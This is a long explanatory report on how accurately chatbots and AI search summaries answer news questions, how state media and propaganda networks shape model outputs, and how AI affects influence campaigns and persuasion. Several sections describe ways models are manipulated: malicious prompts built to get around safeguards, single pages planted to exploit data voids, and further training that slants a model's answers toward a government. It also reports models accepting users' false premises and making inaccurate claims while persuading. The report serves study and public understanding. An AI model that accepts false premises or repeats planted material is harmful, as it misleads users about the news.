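In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. Someone who believed them might ask a chatbot, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" In written text, a "why" question is usually followed by a reason, so a model that follows this pattern will supply one. To answer well, it has to reject the false premise. Post-training can make the model less likely to do this if the people who rate its answers prefer agreement to correction.

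A model can go along with a falsehood it can recognise. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) describes an audit in which models produced false statements, identified them as false and then faced a user who treated them as true. Claude resisted strongly, GPT and Grok moderately, and Gemini and DeepSeek weakly. The ranking may have changed since 2025.

Training models to question premises more often would not be enough, because they can also reject true ones. The EBU's journalists asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two of them had just spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned on a planned eight-day mission. Gemini replied that this had not happened and suggested the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film.

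### What journalists found in answers about the news

For the EBU's study, which the BBC helped to lead, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They used a common set of 30 questions of the kind their audiences ask, and some added local questions. Journalists assessed over 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The main percentages are based on the 2,709 answers to the common questions.

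The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which was a serious problem in 31%. Typically, the linked page did not contain the claim, or the answer gave no source. In 14% of the answers, context that a reader would need was missing. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20%, the closest figure here to a rate of false answers. These percentages overlap because an answer could have several problems.

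Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three chatbots. All four had similar rates of serious accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

The subject of the question affected how often answers had significant issues more than the choice of chatbot did. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. They found them in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had kept changing, and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The trade war question is partly a matter of interpretation, so two careful journalists might mark the same answer differently.

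The study probably overstates the problem somewhat. Each question asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users would never do. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since chatbots draw on their work and may take their audience. But quotations can be checked against the record. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the wording or attribution. Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham contained two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere.

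The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant issue in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with serious inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. The rounds covered 362 and 237 answers, so the larger fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Some details of the method had changed, but the BBC had also moved from paid to free versions of three of the four products, which should have made improvement harder.

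### Tests built on false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, asks chatbots only about claims it knows are false. In August 2025, it tested ten chatbots on ten such claims. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes three styles of prompt. A neutral prompt asks whether the claim is true, a leading prompt assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt is written to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

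According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of their responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, they almost stopped declining to answer. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the first two rows.

| Response to a prompt about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
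|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gives no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunks the claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots spread more falsehoods and corrected more of them because they were answering questions that they used to avoid. In 2024, they answered 69% of the prompts and repeated the false claim in 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false (18 / 69). If they had answered the rest with the same accuracy, ending refusals alone would have raised the share of prompts that got a false answer from 18% to 26%.

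NewsGuard attributes the other nine points to web search, which exposed the chatbots to unreliable pages. The prompts they had been refusing may also have been the harder ones, or the claims of August 2025 may have been more difficult. NewsGuard's older "fail rate", which counts a refusal as a failure, fell from 49% to 35% between the same two audits. Whether the chatbots got worse therefore depends on whether a false answer is worse than none, as it usually is for someone deciding whether to believe a rumour.

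The monthly figures also vary too much for two Augusts to establish a trend. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the fail rate dropped from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. NewsGuard attributed the high June figure to a surge of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. Results for individual chatbots are even less reliable because each chatbot is tested on only 30 prompts, three for each of ten claims. The error rates The Decoder lists for August 2025, 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, correspond to three and five answers.

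The rate was lower in January 2026, when 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same chatbots on ten false claims in May, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

### A comparison with ordinary search

Web search is a useful baseline for chatbots' error rates because people who don't ask a chatbot will usually search the web. The American broadcaster NPR compared the two in August 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each and put all 30 to six chatbots with web access.

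NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with a correct reply or a challenge to the premise, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three quarters of the answers met this standard, and every chatbot rejected the premise of the monastery question. Abu-Fadel reports that 12 of the 180 answers, or about 7%, did not challenge the story in any way.

The rest fell in between. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunks.

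Ordinary search did worse, with 18 of 120 results pages (15%) failing NPR's test. A page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. This test was lenient, because a page could pass on one sound link that a user would never have opened. However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the failure rate.

Taken together, the AI summaries that now appear above many search results debunked most of the stories, but they failed more often than the chatbots or the ordinary links. Google's AI Overview appeared for all but three questions and mostly got them right, while the summaries in Microsoft's Bing appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed.

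Google spokesperson Davis Thompson objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. He is right that the results don't measure an everyday error rate, but that doesn't weaken the comparison between tools, because each was given the same questions. The links are a weaker defence, since people who see an AI Overview rarely check it against its sources.

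### Claims that the sources don't support

Google's AI Overviews use a version of Gemini to summarise web pages and link to them, so researchers can check the summaries against the pages. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an Overview. They used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of the linked pages.

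The linked pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no linked page mentioned the point. For 2.7%, a page contradicted the claim, and for 1.4%, the pages disagreed with one another. One Overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, although its source said the craft would only loop around it.

An unsupported claim can still be true. For example, Overviews about the weather contained live temperatures that had changed by the time the researchers saved the page. Xu and colleagues also did not read links to social media. If those links had supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that contained them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

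Results were much worse for harder questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the pages linked in its AI Overviews supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a link. In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the linked pages recommended.

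Xu and colleagues found 94.8% support for claims about health, so the topic can't explain the difference. Their searches were short and popular, while Agnoli and colleagues used questions averaging 44 words, many with medical details. The two teams also used different software to judge support. Agnoli and colleagues' program was stricter than human readers, and although they corrected for this, their estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page linked in the Overview, while Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against its own links.

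Agnoli and colleagues then used a language model to grade the answers' accuracy against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Of the Overviews that were given a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made such a claim. A general check evidently misses errors that a specialist would look for.

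Better-supported Overviews were no more accurate than poorly supported ones, and those without links scored about the same as the rest. Perhaps the model writes much of the answer from what it learned in training and then finds pages to go with it. Agnoli and colleagues could not test that explanation, but their result means a link beside a medical claim is little evidence that the claim is true.

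Oumi, a company that makes software for checking AI output, found a similar split with simpler questions. About 91% of Overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. TechSpot reported that Google called that test flawed too, again saying it did not reflect real searches.

### What the figures mean for everyday use

| Test | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failures |
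|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, mid-2025 | News questions from audiences | A significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims, some in malicious prompts | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Foreign propaganda, in neutral or leading questions | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | Trending searches | A claim that the linked pages don't support | 11% of claims |
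| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions with a known pitfall | Making the error that physicians had named | 22% |

NewsGuard and NPR asked only about false claims, so their rates measure how chatbots respond to falsehoods rather than how often chatbots state them in ordinary use. NewsGuard also used malicious prompts, which raise its figure further, since few people try to trick a chatbot into repeating propaganda. Error rates also look lower when counted per claim than per answer. If one of the twelve claims in an Overview is false, about 92% of its claims are right, but the answer as a whole still contains a falsehood.

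The EBU's results may also be out of date, because the study tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old. Scores on AA-Omniscience suggest that newer models guess wrongly far less often. But those scores measure recall, and a model that recalls more facts can still rely on an inaccurate web page about that day's news.

None of these studies took a random sample of what people ask chatbots, so nobody can derive an everyday error rate from them. The rate is probably well below 35% for plain questions about well-documented subjects. It will be higher for breaking news, obscure facts and long medical questions, where users are also least able to notice a mistake. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article on an audit of six chatbots, reports that accuracy also varied substantially by region and fell when prompts were imperfect.

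According to the same article, about half of American adults who get news from chatbots have come across information they believed was inaccurate. This figure leaves out errors they didn't notice and may include accurate information they mistook for errors. About a third said they had trouble telling true claims from false ones.

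## Can governments and propagandists shape what a model says?

A chatbot's answer depends on text that other people wrote, so anyone who controls enough of that text may be able to influence the answer. A government that controls the press controls much of the text in that country's language that developers collect for pretraining. Propagandists can publish web pages for chatbots to find when they search. A government can also order developers under its jurisdiction to make their models give or avoid certain answers.

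The best evidence concerns pretraining, where governments may have influenced models without trying to.

### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies to test whether press control in one country affects models made in another. Five of the studies concern China, where the researchers could identify text that the state had written or selected. They combined 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine through approved material.

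The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, an open dataset made from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The researchers counted every run of five words in each document. If the lists a and b hold these counts for two documents, the similarity between them is

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 0 when the documents share no run of five words and 1 when they are identical. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

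A match usually means that two documents share some passages, not that one is a full copy of the other. Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the state's wording had spread to other parts of the web. The researchers point out that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one, but this compares documents that share passages with whole pages from a single site. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to one, which is still large.

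Companies might filter out such text before training, so the second study tested five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of each of 1,000 phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The researchers estimated that the state media phrases were harder to predict than the others, which makes it less likely that the models were guessing phrases they had never seen.

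The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and another on ordinary Chinese web pages. All the versions then had the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a model that had no extra pretraining.

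After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese, where 50% would mean no effect. This figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. The original model's answer described China as an autocracy, while the answer from the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democratic country. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so, which suggests that the scripted text has an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general.

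This was a true experiment, because the researchers chose the training text for each version. It shows that state text can cause the change, but not how large the change is in a commercial model. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the state articles last, when they probably affect the weights most, and its training data included little other Chinese text to balance them.

The effect was strongest in Chinese, so Waight and colleagues expected commercial models to describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, they put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had come from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, so Chinese prompts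 did not simply produce more favourable answers on every topic. When a language model was the judge, the figure for China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Both studies show that the language of the prompt changes the answer, but they can't show that state media is the reason, because the researchers had no control over how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models. People writing in Chinese might be more favourable to China for other reasons.

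The sixth study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. The researchers asked four models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language favoured those in power more than the English answer did. This is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. The researchers ruled out some explanations by showing that the pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead, and that it mostly remained when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison.

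Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each of the six studies could have other explanations, some harmless, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all the results together. Their conclusion about the direction of the effect is reasonable, though none of the studies measures its size in a product people use.

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then the commercial models it had tested were obsolete, so the researchers repeated the memorisation test, the language comparison and the country comparison on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports that the findings hold for recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. With GPT-5.5, the link with press freedom appeared across 38 countries. The researchers have no evidence that governments were trying to influence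 models in the past, but they expect some to try now.

### Publishing in bulk

Russia is the government most suspected of trying to shape what models say. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a new language model whose developers removed the network from their training data, puts the network's output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pulse-Z cites a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and later as many as 23,000. The 2024 figures don't agree, since 6,000 a day is only about 2.2 million a year, but both describe a very large operation.

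According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than people. Researchers call this "LLM grooming". The term covers two separate claims: that propagandists are trying to influence models, and that publishing in bulk does influence them.

At least one pro-Kremlin propagandist aims to influence AI models. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan telling a meeting in Moscow that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark doesn't show that he speaks for the Pravda network.

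There is little evidence that propaganda has influenced models through their pretraining data. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the web archive Common Crawl held about 40,000 of the Pravda network's English pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is a tiny share of the archive, since one monthly release contains around 2 billion items, but it could matter on subjects that few other sites cover.

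A page in the archive does not necessarily reach a model. DFRLab gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article in which the Russian state outlet RT made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. The test could not cover most of the Pravda network's articles because they appeared after the model's training data ended. Reciting an article when given its opening is also different from repeating its claims in answer to an ordinary question.

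### Grooming or a shortage of reliable sources?

Most tests of the Pravda network concern web search. In March 2025, NewsGuard put the network's false claims to ten chatbots, which repeated them about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, used obscure prompts designed to get around safeguards, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also sells a product that protects chatbots against such claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

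Alyukov and colleagues propose a different explanation, the "data void", which is a subject with few good sources. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only propaganda, however little of it there is. The researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two cities, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% (34 answers) linked to the Pravda network.

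All 34 links to the network came from the ten prompts about narrow or obscure claims, and none from the three about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. If volume alone were enough, links should have appeared on all kinds of subjects, so this result fits the data-void explanation. But three prompts are not many, and nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot. Counting links also can't detect claims that a model absorbed in pretraining, because the model repeats those without a link.

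*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because the researchers controlled the supply of pages. They chose 56 subjects with little reliable coverage and published a single page on each. Three chatbots used material from these pages or linked to them in 31% of their answers. Only 26.8% of those answers carried a warning about the planted page. A propagandist therefore doesn't need thousands of articles to get material into a chatbot's answers when a subject has little reliable coverage.

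But Guerra and colleagues put the pages there on purpose. A shortage of good sources explains why a planted page succeeds but doesn't explain why someone planted it, so the two explanations are compatible. Bulk publication may even work by filling data voids, because a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will cover many subjects that nobody else does, whether or not it looks for them. Morgan Wack's working paper, as NPR describes it, also points to both causes. Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

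Sadeghi reports that chatbots were especially prone to cite the Pravda network in languages with fewer reliable sources online, such as Finnish, Danish and Gaelic, which supports the idea that scarcity plays a role. By May 2025, she adds, some chatbots had stopped citing the network but still repeated Russian falsehoods and linked to other unreliable sites instead, so the falsehoods evidently did not depend on that one network. *SWARM* (2026), a study of Russian propaganda in search results, found that a list of known propaganda sites missed 251 documents that supported such narratives. Of these, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

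The choice of subject also explains why estimates of the problem differ so much. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately asked about poorly covered subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. The British think tank Demos tested claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet on five models. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their source.

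Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, generated a much larger set of 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Even when the questions came from propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with it, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Someone who asks a chatbot about the war in general is therefore unlikely to get the Kremlin's version, but the risk is much higher for someone who asks it to check an obscure rumour.

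### Answers that a government requires

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". A developer can comply by adding a filter to its own service or by training the model differently, but people who download the weights get only the effects of the training.

Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, with GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. In an earlier NewsGuard test that Sadeghi describes, DeepSeek's chatbot gave the Chinese government's official position on the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, while the other leading chatbots correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

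Neither test isolates the effect of the law. DeepSeek may have used more Chinese text in pretraining, which would also make its model more favourable to China. The gap appears in English too, which hints that the company's own choices matter, because extra Chinese text affected Llama 2 most strongly in Chinese. The results are also weak evidence about newer Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which come from other companies and may behave differently.

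Public weights let outsiders investigate this further. DeepSeek also published the base model from which it made R1. Researchers can put the same questions to both models, and any slant that appears only in R1 must come from later training. They can't tell from this comparison whether a government asked for the slant. DFRLab chose a base model for its test because later training can hide what a model memorised.

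Outsiders can also change a model's answers by training it further. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. The release did not change the answers in DeepSeek's own app, where DeepSeek still chose which version to run. Further training can also push a model towards a government's position, as it did when Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2. They chose that model partly because it fits on a single high-end chip, so a propagandist would not need a large budget to do the same.

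## Does disinformation made with AI change beliefs or votes?

Most propaganda campaigns still rely on fake news sites, videos and social media accounts, which generative AI has made cheaper to produce. In experiments, a conversation with a chatbot can shift political opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. But there is little sign that AI has decided an election, probably because few people see AI-made propaganda and even fewer spend long on it.

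### What campaigns use AI for

Large influence campaigns used to need many staff. At its peak in 2016, a team of 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 posts, memes and other items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Language models can now write and translate such material, and other AI tools can generate faces, voices and presenters.

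Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed several well-documented influence campaigns in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, a company that tracks such operations. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them imitating news outlets and political groups in the United States, France and Canada. Its operators used language models to rewrite articles from real outlets, and sometimes left their instructions to the model in the published text. Spamouflage, a pro-China operation, gave its accounts AI-generated faces and posted videos with synthetic news presenters. Another network, very likely based in China, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to republish articles from Chinese state television in several languages.

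These campaigns had become faster and larger, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that their quality was still low. Presenters' lips didn't match their words, scripts contained grammatical errors, and some republished articles still carried the state broadcaster's logo. Few real users responded. One pro-China network of YouTube channels had 120 million views but also little genuine engagement. Likes and shares leave out people who watch without reacting, but the view count doesn't show how many viewers were real or attentive.

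*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a newer analysis by Two Six Technologies, found a different pattern among thousands of covert pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The accounts halved their posting over that period. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled for the pro-Russia accounts, and the median number of languages they used rose from two to six. More of them also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. The company thinks AI did the translating, but it could not observe the operators at work.

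The two analyses conflict less than they appear to, because they covered different material. Two Six Technologies studied long-lived accounts on one platform and left out accounts created to push a single story. Many of Graphika's examples are websites and video channels, where output may have kept growing. Both analyses found that most of the material gets almost no attention. The typical account on X got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, about 15 pro-Russia accounts with tens of thousands of followers did better, but still averaged only 17 to 22 reactions per post.

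AI has made small elections worth attacking. Graphika reports that 103 coordinated accounts posted AI-generated cartoons of candidates before Tibetan exiles voted in February 2026, while related accounts published articles in English and Tibetan. Before AI, the operators would have needed an illustrator and a fluent translator. In Bangladesh, Facebook users circulated a fake video of a retired Pakistani officer telling people not to vote for the Jamaat-e-Islami party. Graphika also calls AI essential to a network of 176 accounts that posted links about once a minute before Colombia's elections, but it shows only that the posting was automated, which doesn't require AI. Graphika did not measure the effect on votes in any of the three elections.

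Some recent AI-written disinformation is good enough to fool editors. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized news outlets. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) quotes a researcher who said that legitimate outlets had published some of the stories. A story in a real newspaper benefits from credibility that a fake site would have to build for itself. OpenAI could detect the operation because the operatives used its service rather than an open model.

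### One propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly was a fake American news site in a Russian influence operation. Its operators at first copied articles from other sites nearly word for word. Around September 20, 2023, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them, as some of the articles accidentally revealed. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) measured what AI had changed by comparing articles from before and after this switch, drawing on 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

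After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months beforehand, so the researchers used an earlier, busier period as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. Other changes at the site may also have contributed, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from the effect of AI.

The researchers also measured how varied the articles were. A program estimated what proportion of each article, p₁, p₂ and so on, belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the entropy:

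H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 0 if an article has a single topic and rises as its content spreads more evenly across topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles mixed more topics, though this does not show that the site as a whole covered more. The operators had also begun to use a wider range of sources. The model could give a mainstream article the partisan slant they wanted, or translate one from Russian, so they no longer depended on a few sites that already shared their views.

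In a survey experiment, Wack and colleagues found that the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones and readers did not find the site less credible. The operators had therefore increased their output without an obvious loss of quality. This is consistent with Graphika's finding of low quality elsewhere, because DC Weekly's model only had to rewrite articles by professional journalists, which is easier than producing a convincing video.

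Most of these articles were probably there to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that it could present more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, as news. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Average engagement can therefore understate a campaign's influence, because a single success may matter more than thousands of articles that nobody reads. The yacht story also spread because people with large audiences repeated it, which AI can't guarantee.

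### How much of it could do harm

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues tried to sort harmful falsehoods from trivial ones. They judged that 46 of the 112 items in their Full Fact collection had substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as vigilante violence, financial loss or a dangerous decision about health. The other 66 had little or none. In 24 of those, too few people believed the claim for it to lead to harm. Another 19 concerned something inconsequential, and 17 were only narrowly inaccurate. In the remaining six, the people who believed the claim lacked the means or the motive to act on it.

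These are judgments of potential harm, not counts of actual harm. The dangerous share of all AI-generated falsehoods is probably lower than 41%, because the collection is not a complete or random sample and fact-checkers tend to choose claims that seem important. AI's role was certain in only 33 items, so some of the potential harm may come from material that people made without it.

Politics was the most common subject, appearing in 71 items. Political harm is the hardest to trace, because a voter who sees a fake video also sees real news, talks to friends and usually already has a preferred party.

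### The case that election effects are exaggerated

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that commentators have greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. Nearly half the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and the predicted disaster did not happen. Simon and Altay think it was never likely, because voters' loyalties often go back to early adulthood or before, a new message has to compete with everything else voters see, and even expensive campaigns change few minds.

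They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election had no detectable effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. If professional advertising does so little, using AI to produce more of it for less money should not do much either.

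The argument is strong for advertisements and weaker for conversations, which campaigns could not previously automate. It is also based on elections held when few campaigns used AI much. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million in the US midterm campaign. Their value in the 2024 cycle was $50,000. Better detection may explain part of this increase, although the project said its 2026 count was almost certainly too low.

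A conservative group released AI-generated advertisements that distorted the words and positions of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas (Tuquero, 2026, *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*). Talarico won in November. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, calls him one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election and concludes that such advertisements did not sway voters.

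That conclusion is plausible, but one election result can't establish it. Talarico might have won by more without the advertisements, and Republicans did badly across the country for reasons that had little to do with AI. An effect of one or two points would not be visible in the result. But the midterms rule out the more extreme predictions, since campaigns spent far more on AI than in 2024 and no obvious upset followed.

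### What a chatbot can do in an experiment

Experiments can detect smaller effects because the researchers decide who receives a message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest one, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, covering 707 political issues in all. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The model tried to persuade people in the treatment group, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

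Conversation worked better than a written message. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
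| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages to individuals, the method people have feared most since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, had the smallest effect on persuasion. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims a model made, and each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values or draw out their own experiences made it less persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive.

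Many of the extra claims were false. A language model whose ratings closely matched those of human fact-checkers judged 81% of all claims accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Perhaps it ran out of facts it could state reliably. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

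Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, Hackenburg says very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match huge proprietary ones.

Fine-tuning the open models on 9,000 persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive. They became more persuasive when they wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and a second model picked the most promising one. The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion. A propagandist who wanted to avoid closed services would therefore need to collect suitable conversations and train an open model to pick replies, which is well within a government's means but harder than downloading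 Llama.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. The models were still more persuasive, by 4.6 points. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to short replies at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The models' advantage evidently came from how much they could write, so it might disappear in formats that allow little text.

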